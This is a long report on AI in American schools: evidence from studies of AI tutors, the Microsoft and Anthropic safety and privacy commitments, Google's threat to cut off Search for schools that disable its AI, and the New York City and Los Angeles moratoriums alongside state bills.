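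None of the ten principles requires proof of educational benefit. Principle 8 comes closest, because it requires Microsoft to test its tools on different groups of students. If a tool performs materially worse for students of color, students with disabilities or English learners, Microsoft must disclose the problem and present a plan to fix it before deploying the tool. But a tool that didn't help any students learn could still pass, because it would perform equally badly for every group. The researchers who run the independent equity study could choose to measure learning, but they aren't required to.

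### Is there "no evidence" that AI helps children learn?

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research in November 2026. Their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Many of the papers provide useful descriptions of how people use AI, but these can't show whether it helped.

Of the 52 studies, 42 tested tools for students, mostly in colleges. The previous edition, in March, included no studies of students using AI in American schools, and the new one added five.

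Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce their work. Neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoy working with AI without learning more, and no study has yet shown whether gains last over the long term.

Some of the best evidence that chatbots can harm learning comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it but scored 17 percent worse on an exam without it. A version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance mostly avoided this harm.

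Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same problem in records from ALEKS, an American math platform. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to such problems fell by about 25 percent relative to problems that were hard to paste. The researchers inferred AI use rather than observing it directly. If they are right, removing Copilot from school accounts wouldn't solve the problem, because students can use other chatbots at home.

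Some evidence from schools is also favorable. Schechter and colleagues ran two studies of sixth graders in American schools who used Coursemojo, an AI tool that asks questions and gives feedback on reading and writing. These students scored higher on state tests than students with standard lessons, by about 8 points in one study and 10.5 in the other. The studies weren't randomized, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

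Golin's statement that there is "no evidence" is therefore wrong. He could have said that there is no consistent evidence, or none about young children. His other claim, that there is growing evidence that AI undermines learning, is well supported when students use a chatbot to get answers.

### Trials of AI tutors

Two school trials of AI tutors, both published in 2026, produced gains, one clear and one small. The researchers measured these gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

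The larger gain came from a trial of Google's own product in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half their math lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the objectives, wrote opening prompts, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterward.

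Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which makes Google's involvement less of a concern. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, also lists a final panel of 1,423 students, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

Students who were already good at math gained more. The researchers estimate that a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The trial also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the planned lessons and paired work around it. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this, writing that the program "is not a technological fix". Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so the same program might add less in a well-staffed American school.

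*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, students behind in math were assigned to practice on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which sometimes included software without an AI tutor.

Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason the gain was no larger is that students seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

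In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan instead emphasizes the gain of 0.14 standard deviations that the researchers estimate for a full year of active participation. That is a worthwhile gain for a program that costs about $15 per student per year, but the estimate is for the whole program, not the AI tutor.

Another experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, with almost 7,000 middle school students, better isolates the tutor's effect. All the students practiced on a math platform, but only some had AI help. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, its effect was too small and uncertain to count as a clear gain.

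These results fit poorly with Spelhaug's argument. The Tennessee students used an AI tutor that withheld answers, and they worked in small groups with a teacher or specialist during scheduled sessions. This was hardly casual use, yet the researchers detected little benefit from adding the AI.

Results from higher education conflict. Walker and colleagues include a 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group reported spending less time on it (3.2 hours versus 5.8) and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. That group used an ordinary chatbot with no guidance, so the trial provides little evidence about purpose-built tutors.

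Another trial had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters, and students did better on supervised, in-person exams when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The instructors' knowledge of their students may explain the different result, but so could the courses or the tools. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. None of these results is a good guide to how a 13-year-old would use Copilot.

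### What Microsoft's own researchers found

In Keierleber's article, Spelhaug's remark about exploring and contextualizing links to a Cambridge University Press page about note-taking. The page is based on a study that offers his argument only limited support. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) tested 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. Eight of the twelve researchers worked for Microsoft Research and the other four for Cambridge University Press & Assessment.

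The students studied two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both, and took a test three days later. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. The study didn't include students who only read the passages, so it can't show whether using the chatbot was better than reading alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, though a better model wouldn't necessarily make students think harder about what they read.

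The result fits Spelhaug's view that students shouldn't just be left with a chatbot. It also fits Clancy's worry about what AI replaces, since the students who gave up note-taking for the chatbot learned less. Yet most students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. A school that judged Copilot by asking students whether they liked it could easily overestimate how much it helped them learn.

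### Would Study and Learn solve the problem?

None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tested Study and Learn. The nearest comparison is probably a small trial of ChatGPT's Study Mode, which also asks guiding questions. Kao and colleagues ran the trial with 90 tenth graders in Taiwan. Students who used the AI scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or no extra help.

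But Walker and colleagues also include studies in which this kind of design didn't help. Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more when a chatbot gave the answer and an explanation immediately than when it started with encouragement and hints. In German schools, Fütterer and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding learning-strategy prompts to a standard chatbot.

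Limiting students to Study and Learn mode is still a sensible precaution, because it makes answers harder to copy, and copying is the use with the clearest risk. But Microsoft hasn't shown that students learn more with the mode than with a textbook and pencil.

### Does AI belong in the classroom?

The answer depends partly on age, and the research is very uneven:

| Students | Evidence on using AI themselves |
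|---|---|
| Below fifth grade | No study in the Stanford review focuses on them |
| Middle school | Gains in Sierra Leone and for American sixth graders using a reading and writing tool; little sign that AI tutors added much in two large American math trials |
| High school | Gains in some small studies of guided tools; worse exam results after use of an ordinary chatbot in Turkey |
| College | The largest group of studies, with gains, losses and many results showing no difference |

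Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, also said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood. Oreopoulos and Low cite one relevant experiment in American elementary schools, with a literacy platform that adapts to each student. Children used it for only minutes a week. They used it more when human tutors encouraged them to, but their achievement didn't improve.

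For elementary schools, the critics have the better argument. Nobody has good evidence that chatbots help young children learn, and using one takes time away from reading or a teacher. Microsoft's block on Copilot for students marked as under 13 is consistent with the critics' caution, but it doesn't cover all of the company's classroom products.

For teenagers, the evidence supports neither side completely. Spelhaug is right that the way students use AI matters, but his claim that guided use is valuable "in many scenarios" has less support. A school could reasonably try AI in teacher-planned lessons, as long as students also take tests without it. The case for giving students a general chatbot and hoping they use it well is much weaker.

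Well-being is harder to judge, because there is even less research on schoolchildren. In a two-week trial by Chan and colleagues, university students who discussed social problems with AI companions became more confident socially. That is a poor guide to how confiding in a chatbot all year might affect a 13-year-old, so Microsoft's ban on companion features is a reasonable precaution. Clancy's worry is closer to the routine use of AI for schoolwork, and Walker and colleagues found little evidence on how that affects students socially or emotionally.

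Keeping AI away from students wouldn't remove every risk either, because teachers could still use it. In a Turkish trial, Sungu and colleagues gave teachers a chatbot for planning lessons and preparing materials. The teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI.

Golin wants a five-year pause to wait for evidence, but that evidence has to come from students who use the products, so a pause would need an exception for trials. To test whether Study and Learn works, a district could turn it on for randomly chosen grades, as the researchers did with Khanmigo in Tennessee, and compare students' scores on tests taken without AI.

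## Have Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the same rules?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had signed the Standard, and OpenAI had discussed it but hadn't announced signing it. Google, the leading supplier of technology to American schools, had made no public commitment to it. Google was also in a dispute with school districts over whether they could refuse its AI and still use its search engine. Signing the Standard probably wouldn't have prevented that dispute, because the Standard doesn't cover search.

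Josh Golin of Fairplay told Gecker that the protections would be effective only if all AI companies signed, "especially the tech giants". Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology also wanted wider adoption. Golin exaggerates a little, since Microsoft's promises help districts that use its AI, whatever Google does. But a student might use a Google laptop, a Microsoft chatbot and a small company's reading app on the same day, and one company's contract would protect the student for only part of that use.

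| Company | AI product for schools | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot and its study mode | Signed in September; districts must ask for the protections |
| Anthropic | Claude for Teachers | Joined in November; the AFT says the protections apply automatically |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teachers | In talks in September; no signature announced |
| Google | Gemini | No public commitment |

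### Anthropic's agreement

The AFT and its New York affiliate announced Anthropic's agreement on 10 November, and it took effect the same day, Modan reported. The agreement covers Claude for Teachers, a version of Anthropic's chatbot for educators and school staff.

The biggest difference from Microsoft's arrangement is how a district gets the protections. Districts have to ask Microsoft for them. Anthropic's protections apply automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to the union's account in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). That is better for a small district whose staff have never heard of the Standard.

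The contract makes it less certain that the protections apply automatically. Anthropic's signed copy has the same definitions as Microsoft's and describes the ten principles as binding toward a customer "who has opted in". It also gives Anthropic 90 days, until about 8 February 2027, to make the protections available on request. Anthropic could solve the problem by putting the protections into its standard terms for schools, but until a district has seen them there, it should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that they apply.

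Automatic protection was probably easier for Anthropic to offer than for Microsoft. Anthropic opened Claude for Teachers to whole schools and districts only on 28 August, according to its *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). Each school or district accepts the same K-12 terms and a student data privacy agreement before it starts using the product. Microsoft has many years of contracts with districts, some with local additions.

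Teachers who signed up on their own have less protection, because the Standard covers only use under an agreement between a school or district and the company. Anthropic has offered free accounts to individual teachers since July. When a district joins, Anthropic moves accounts registered with the district's email domain into the district's system. Until then, a teacher still has Anthropic's promise not to train models on Claude for Teachers data, but the district has no contract to enforce.

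Anthropic also had less to change than Microsoft. In May, AFT president Randi Weingarten told Education Week that AI companies had been slow to accept the union's standards because they would have to change their products. A ban on companion features for students requires few changes to a product that students don't use. The rules would matter much more if Anthropic later sold districts a study tool for children.

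### OpenAI's talks

In September, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was discussing a safety and privacy pact with the AFT. Weingarten told Gioino that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to make such an agreement and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic signed two months later. In his 2 December account of the agreement, Keierleber named only Anthropic as having joined Microsoft.

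Three months of talks are not a refusal, since Microsoft's negotiations also took months. OpenAI also has a reason to keep talking, because it helps fund the Academy and has offered ChatGPT for Teachers since November 2025. But districts that use ChatGPT for Teachers can't yet rely on the Standard to protect their data.

The Academy evidently thought OpenAI might sign. The text Microsoft signed includes a note on "zero data retention", which means that a company doesn't store prompts or answers after a session, and the note gives an OpenAI service as the example. A company that hasn't kept prompts can't later train on them, but it also can't produce them for an investigation, so the note makes the Academy responsible for keeping any records it needs.

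OpenAI may already have duties under Microsoft's agreement, because the ban on training extends to Microsoft's subcontractors and partners. The ban would apply to OpenAI if it handled school data for a covered Microsoft product. OpenAI could then be barred from training on a student's essay that came through Microsoft, but be free under the Standard to train on the same essay if a teacher pasted it into ChatGPT.

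### Google's ultimatum

Weingarten contacted Google before the September announcement, hoping it would sign. Google didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether it planned to offer similar protections. Its silence doesn't show that it trains its models on students' work, and a company can make equally strong promises in its own contracts. Google isn't one of the Academy's founding funders, so the union had a weaker relationship with it.

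Two months later, Google made its position on AI much more contentious. On 3 November it confirmed that students would lose access to Google Search if their schools disabled its AI tools, according to Mills (2026), in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access*, on the website Auton AI News. These tools include the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google plans to start blocking access in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

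Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, gave a technical explanation for the decision, citing the "deep integration" of AI and Search, Mills reports. The explanation has some merit, because a search engine now uses AI in many places that users don't see, and maintaining a separate version for schools costs money. But Mills describes the decision as a reversal, which means that Google had been letting schools keep Search without the AI tools. Such a version is therefore possible, though the integration may make it inconvenient to maintain.

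NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reports that Google's plan left some parents and educators wondering about the company's motives. Google may want students to get used to Gemini before they choose a chatbot for themselves. That would make commercial sense, but it is a guess, and the cost of supporting two versions could also explain the decision.

### How Los Angeles and Congress responded

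The Los Angeles school district had already restricted student use of AI in September, so Google's terms would have forced it to give up either its policy or Google Search. At first the district said only that it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*, 10 November 2026).

By 27 November, the Los Angeles school district, which enrolls about half a million students, had disabled the AI summaries in Google searches on the devices it issues to students. The district made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and students, according to Bridie Lee, a leader of the parent group Schools Beyond Screens LA, cited in PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

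Los Angeles has shown that a district can remove the summaries from its own devices, at least for now, but it has no promise from Google that Search will stay available in January. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that districts were still demanding a permanent workaround and considering whether to drop Google's products entirely.

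Students, teachers and parents protested across the street from Google's Chicago office on 11 November. On 1 December, parents from eight states sued for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). A switch that turns Gemini off could satisfy a district that wants to choose its own settings, but these parents want Google to remove it even from schools that would leave it on.

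In a letter reported on 1 December, 39 Democrats in Congress called on federal regulators to investigate Google over the threat to cut off Search, according to Keierleber. The letter can't compel an investigation, but if regulators did open one, they could demand internal documents showing why Google made the decision.

Mills reports that former FTC chair Lina Khan accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Antitrust lawyers call this tying, which means that a company with power over one product makes customers take a second product to get the first. Courts usually ask whether the company has that power and whether the products are separate.

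A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a ruling Google has contested. Phillips's point about "deep integration" would help Google argue that Search and its AI are now one product, but the earlier opt-out is good evidence against that. This would be an unusual tying case because schools don't pay for Search, so the letter's signers have better grounds for an investigation than for assuming that Google broke the law.

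### Would the Standard have prevented this?

If Google had accepted Weingarten's invitation in September, the Standard would almost certainly not have covered AI Overviews, because they are part of a general-purpose search engine. It would very likely have covered AI features designed specifically for teachers and students. Coverage of the school version of Gemini would have been unclear, as it is for Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

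For any covered product, Google would have had to let a district that opted in turn the AI off, but Google's plan already allows schools to do that. Critics object to what schools lose when they turn it off, and the Standard has no clear rule against withdrawing one product because a customer refuses another. Principle 9 forbids barriers that make it harder to move data or services to a new provider. A district could try to stretch that rule to cover Search, but it would probably lose.

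Google could also have left the Standard on 60 days' notice, roughly as much warning as it gave schools about Search. A law requiring companies to offer schools their ordinary services without generative AI would deal with the problem directly. Lawmakers would have to define generative AI carefully, since a rule against all AI in search could ban spelling correction.

### Who has the bargaining power?

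Laird noted that financial clout often helps a district get better privacy terms, but the Google dispute suggests that it has limits. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, had no agreement that made Google change its plan, so it changed its own devices.

Leaving Google altogether would be expensive. Ortutay and colleagues describe Google's learning tools and Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run its software, as deeply embedded in American classrooms. If a replacement laptop cost $300, a district of 4,000 students would have to spend $1.2 million on laptops alone. It would also have to train teachers and move years of files and assignments to another system.

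Replacing only the search engine would be much cheaper, because students can use other search engines on a Chromebook. This makes Google's threat weaker than it first appears. A district would still have to check the replacement, because Microsoft's Bing also produces AI answers and the Standard excludes search, whoever supplies it.

The companies' positions also fit their commercial interests. Microsoft competes with Google for school contracts, and Anthropic is new to the market, so both gain from looking more trustworthy than Google, which already leads the market. These incentives don't make Microsoft's or Anthropic's promises insincere, but they suggest that a voluntary standard will more easily attract companies that need schools' trust than the company schools find hardest to leave.

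Districts might have more influence if they acted together. If New York, Los Angeles and a few hundred smaller districts all refused Google's terms, Google would risk losing a generation of users in some of its largest markets. The union can help organize that pressure, but the Standard gives it no authority over a company that hasn't signed.

### The smaller companies

Many of the AI products in schools come from smaller companies, as Golin pointed out. Better-known ones include MagicSchool AI, SchoolAI and Brisk Teaching, which offered AI tools for teachers before Anthropic and OpenAI did, according to Education Week. Companies like these commonly build their products on a larger company's model and pay for each use.

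Anthropic's signature doesn't protect students who use another company's product built on Claude. For example, a district might buy a reading app from a small company that hasn't signed the Standard and that sends students' answers to Claude for feedback. The Standard protects only educational institutions that license a product from the signer, but here the district's contract is with the small company, which is Anthropic's customer. The Standard's definition of an Educational Product also excludes general-purpose cloud and development services, which are what the small company buys from Anthropic.

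The rules also apply to companies that work for a signer. If Microsoft hired a small firm to process student data for a covered product, that firm would have to meet the same security standards, and Microsoft would be responsible for any breach the firm caused. Sparks lists Khanmigo and PowerSchool, which makes software for student records, among the outside vendors whose data handling the agreement covers. That would be true when they process data on Microsoft's behalf, but a district that buys either product directly needs protections in its contract with that vendor.

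Small companies can sign the Standard. The copy Microsoft signed has spaces for seven more companies, and others could sign separate copies, as Anthropic did. But a firm with twenty employees would struggle with duties such as obtaining several security certifications, paying for a yearly break-in test and funding a peer-reviewed study. Microsoft negotiated exceptions for itself, so a small company might be able to do the same, though exceptions to the security rules would defeat much of the Standard's purpose.

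For most small vendors, the National Data Privacy Agreement is a more realistic starting point, because many districts and companies already use it. A district could add the Standard's ban on AI training to that contract and require the vendor to get the same promise from the company that supplies its model. Without the supplier's promise, the maker of a reading app could keep its own promise while the company behind the model trained on students' answers.

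## How do the critics' demands compare with district and state bans?

New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, gave the critics more of what they wanted than Microsoft did, though for a shorter time than the critics had asked for. Both districts stopped most student use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. Lawmakers in several states proposed longer bans. The broadest, in Texas, failed, and others were still pending in early December.

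### The two district restrictions

New York City set out its policy in the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, a New York City Public Schools page for families. Los Angeles officials explained theirs at a committee meeting, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, a report for the public radio outlet LAist.

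| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Grades | Ban from 2-K through eighth grade; tight limits in high school | All grades |
| Tools | All software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets, or through a district account |
| Exceptions | Students with disabilities and English learners; in high school, career courses and five pilots | None reported in September, though federal disability law still applies |
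| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Planned review | All classroom technology; policy report due in April 2027 | Technology contracts and AI tools; recommendations due by the end of the school year |

New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students. It starts with 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds.

News reports disagree about whether New York City's ban covers high schools. Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) implies in its title that the ban stops at ninth grade, while Sparks wrote that it also covers most high schools. According to the city's policy page, the moratorium ends after eighth grade, but high school students may use generative AI only in supervised career courses, in one of five pilots, or under the exceptions for disability and language. Sparks is wrong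 about the formal ban but close to right about its effect, since the city caps the pilots at 50,000 students, roughly one in six of its high schoolers.

The pilots also take up little student time. A student can join only one, and expected use ranges from 15 minutes a week with Quill, a reading and writing tool, to one class period a week with an Intel program. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) that none of the five is a chatbot. Microsoft's Copilot isn't on the list, so most New York students can't use it in class this year, whatever Microsoft has promised about their data.

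Mamdani also said the city would drop more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features. Schools have to stop using any product whose AI can't be switched off. An adviser, Ailish Brady, confirmed that one of the programs was Amira, a reading tutor. This part of the policy is similar to Kelly Clancy's original complaint, which was about AI reading assessments.

Teachers in New York may still use AI to plan lessons and handle routine tasks, but not to grade, monitor behavior or decide which students move up a grade. The Standard is looser because it allows AI to help with such decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them.

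Los Angeles relies on Lightspeed, a filter that blocks any website or app it classes as an AI tool. The block affects an estimated 378,000 students. (Higher enrollment figures for the district usually include charter schools.) It also works on a personal device if the student signs in with a district account, but the student can sign out and use ChatGPT for homework.

The Los Angeles decision surprised even school board members. In June the board had voted for strict limits on screen time but left AI to a committee. District staff announced the block at that committee's first meeting. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the block but did not expect "a pause for forever".

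Both districts plan to audit their technology contracts and AI tools for data privacy, transparency and accountability, Gecker reported. New York has also promised to look for evidence that products help students learn, but its existing approval process checks only data privacy and security. The city says it is still building the capacity to judge bias, fairness and teaching value, so the checks that critics care about most may take the longest to introduce.

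### How much did the critics get?

Clancy's coalition asked New York for a two-year ban, but the city adopted a one-year ban. When a reporter asked Mamdani why at the press conference, he said the city wanted a set period to judge the results and would extend or amend the policy if the evidence justified it.

What happens when a pause ends matters more than how long it lasts. Fairplay called in April for keeping AI products out of schools until someone proves their value. New York's moratorium expires with the school year unless the city acts, so people who want to keep it have to make the case for extending it. A one-year pause that renewed automatically until the evidence improved would be closer to what Fairplay wants than a five-year pause with a fixed end.

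Los Angeles came nearer than New York to meeting the critics' demand on grades. New York's policy disappointed Clancy, but a Los Angeles parent advocate who had wanted a moratorium in every grade told the committee that "perhaps our work here is done", Education Week reported. Josh Golin of Fairplay would presumably disagree, since the Los Angeles block lasts only one year.

New York City's policy arguably satisfied Randi Weingarten, who signed the Standard, more than any other critic. It adopts the limits she called for in May and extends some of them. It bars student-facing AI through eighth grade, individual screen use through second grade and companion chatbots in every grade. Mamdani noted that she had issued a statement of support that morning.

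Neither policy did much about enforcement. When reporters asked how New York would enforce its rules, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow them, and he described no penalties. The city tells parents with concerns to contact their school or a local education council. If a New York school ignored the moratorium, the district would have to act against its own school, whereas under the Standard a district enforces the rules against a company, so it has a clearer incentive to act.

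Other cities may follow. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up in September to sign a pledge demanding a three-year moratorium. A candidate's pledge is not a policy, but a three-year moratorium would be much closer to the critics' timetable.

### The case against bans

New York and Los Angeles had both already blocked ChatGPT once, soon after its release in late 2022, and later backed away from the bans, as Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* recounts. In March 2026, New York was still proposing guidelines that would have left most student use to teachers' judgment. After a backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark".

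A ban is also harder to apply now than in 2023, when a district could block one website. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) judged it "very difficult" to remove a technology that companies keep adding to other products. New York now has to go through dozens of programs, and Google's threat to withdraw Search from schools that turn off its AI has made the job harder.

Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that schools can control AI on campus but not at home, and that teaching students when to use it may matter more than restricting it. This is a good argument for teenagers, who do much of their written work outside class. It is weaker for seven-year-olds, who are less likely to have a ChatGPT account and would mostly use AI provided by a school.

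A school ban can still be useful even if students use AI at home. Clancy worries partly about what AI replaces during the school day, and a ban gives that time back to books and teachers. To stop cheating, a district would need something else, such as more writing in class.

Some business leaders worry about students' job prospects. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on the city's advisory panel, supported the policy but wants high schoolers to get more than an hour a week with AI career tools. Mamdani agrees with the basic point and said it would be "irresponsible" not to prepare teenagers for a world full of AI. Neither made a strong case for starting in elementary school, and the software a second grader learns today will probably be obsolete long before she applies for a job.

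The best objection to a ban is that it can stop the trials that would show whether the products work. New York partly avoids this by running pilots, but only in high schools, while the largest gap in the research is in the early grades. Schools apply to take part, so those that do may have unusually keen teachers. The city says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan", which would be more useful if the city chose at random among the classes that apply.

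People across the political spectrum support caution. In *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* (Wickham, 2026), Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, says that slowing down makes sense because nobody has tracked students who use AI over the long term. Republican governors in Texas and Florida have also pushed for limits on classroom technology.

### What were the states doing?

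EdSurge's introduction to Keierleber's article refers to "nationwide efforts to ban AI in schools", but the bans he describes are in New York City and Los Angeles. Wickham reported in September that dozens of states had introduced or passed legislation to regulate AI in schools. Such regulation is a much broader category than bans and includes bills that would require schools to teach about AI.

Few of the state efforts date from November or December, since most legislatures do their work in the first half of the year. The clearest December example is a request from a union, the California Federation of Teachers. Jeff Freitas of the union made its case in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) on 2 December, the day Microsoft published its guide. The union wants Governor Gavin Newsom to order a moratorium on AI in the classroom until the state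 passes a law that trains teachers and gives them a say, protects privacy and stops AI from replacing human educators.

In September, California Governor Newsom signed two AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern safeguards and auditors for AI in general. Wickham asked the governor's office what the laws would mean for classrooms and got no response.

New York has the most relevant bills:

- A09190 and its Senate counterpart, S10133, would prohibit most AI in classrooms before high school, except for diagnosis and for certain lessons for students with disabilities. The bill tracker LegiPlex lists them under Texas, but the numbers follow New York's format. They are probably the legislation that Assemblymember Robert Carroll had in mind when he said he had introduced something similar to the city's policy.
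- Senator Andrew Gounardes's Fostering Optimal Classroom Use of Screens Act would go further. According to Gould (2026), in *Make classrooms analog again?*, it would ban generative AI and chatbots, make elementary schools largely screen-free and strengthen student privacy. High school students could have their own school computer only with a parent's consent. The bill exempts students with disabilities who need devices.
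- Senator Shelley Mayer's S.10671 responds to a rural district's plan to use a humanoid robot with AI in its science and arts classes. Post Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026) reports that three senators want it to be the last such plan for a while.

New York's two-year legislative session ends with the calendar year, so bills that haven't passed by then must start again in January. The state already has a student privacy law, Education Law 2-d, which requires every vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what it collects, and meet recognized security standards.

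Texas considered the most sweeping ban. Middleton's 2025 bill, *S.B. No. 382*, proposed that school districts and charter schools "may not use artificial intelligence technology" to teach students, or to replace or supplement a teacher's role. The wording isn't limited to generative AI, so it might have covered math software that adjusts the difficulty of its questions. The bill also has no exception for students with disabilities.

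The bill, SB 382, went to a Texas Senate committee in February 2025 and died there, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. A 2027 bill about concrete plants now has the same number, so a search for SB 382 can give the false impression that Texas is still considering the ban.

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott proposed further limits on classroom screen time, which the Legislature would have to pass (Guo, 2026, *Gov. Abbott proposes further screen limits in K-12 classrooms*). But Focal News' *Texas Lawmakers File Over a Dozen Bills Targeting School Voucher Program* (2026) names Gina Hinojosa as governor-elect, so the proposal may need a new backer. Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills for the 2027 session on 9 November alone (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*).

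Other states were taking different approaches:

- In Florida, the state bodies that oversee public education from pre-K through doctoral programs were introducing policies on AI safety and classroom use in August, according to Waagmeester (2026), in *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D*. This route relies on education officials as well as lawmakers.
- A North Carolina bill with support from both parties would require schools to teach about AI and would set ethical boundaries for it, according to Taylor and Denning (2026), in *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation*.
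- A New Jersey bill would require public school employees to be human, as News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026) reported in September. It would protect teachers' jobs, but students could still use Copilot.

### Which demands would these measures meet?

The table includes New York City's rules where they are the clearest example of a type.

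| Type of measure | Example | Status | Whose demand it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by grade | A09190 and S10133 in New York | Proposed | Weingarten's on elementary schools; Clancy's and Golin's in part, since high schools are left out |
| Ban in all grades | Gounardes's bill in New York | Proposed | Clancy's and Golin's, on keeping AI away from students |
| Parental consent | Gounardes's rule on high school computers | Proposed | None directly, since it covers computers and not AI |
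| Product vetting | New York City's review of classroom technology | District policy | Amelia Vance's call for checks, though by a city and not the federal government |
| Data limits | Education Law 2-d in New York | In force | Elizabeth Laird's wish to put more of the burden on companies, in part |
| Ban on companion chatbots | New York City's rule for all grades | District policy | Weingarten's, and part of Clancy's concern about well-being |
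| Human teachers | New Jersey's bill | Proposed | The April call's condition that AI never take the place of teachers |

Golin's demand for a law that attorneys general and parents can enforce against companies is the hardest to find in district and state bans. A classroom ban usually regulates schools. Middleton's bill, for example, restricted what districts could do but placed no duty on the companies that sell AI. State education officials would normally enforce such a rule by putting pressure on a district that broke it. A parent might complain to them or ask a court to make the district comply, but Microsoft would not be the defendant.

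That isn't necessarily a flaw. A classroom ban is easier to enforce than the Standard because a state can check whether a school is using a chatbot far more easily than it can check how Microsoft trains a model. But a ban wouldn't address data that companies already hold or students' use of AI at home. Golin's two demands therefore need separate legislation, or at least separate parts of the same bill.

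These proposals also lack parental opt-outs. A law could let parents keep their own children off AI tools while other students went on using them. Clancy wants more than that, but an opt-out would be a useful fallback in districts that refuse a moratorium. But teachers would have to prepare a second version of some lessons, and a child who was the only one in class not using AI might feel singled out.

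### Would federal limits on state AI laws get in the way?

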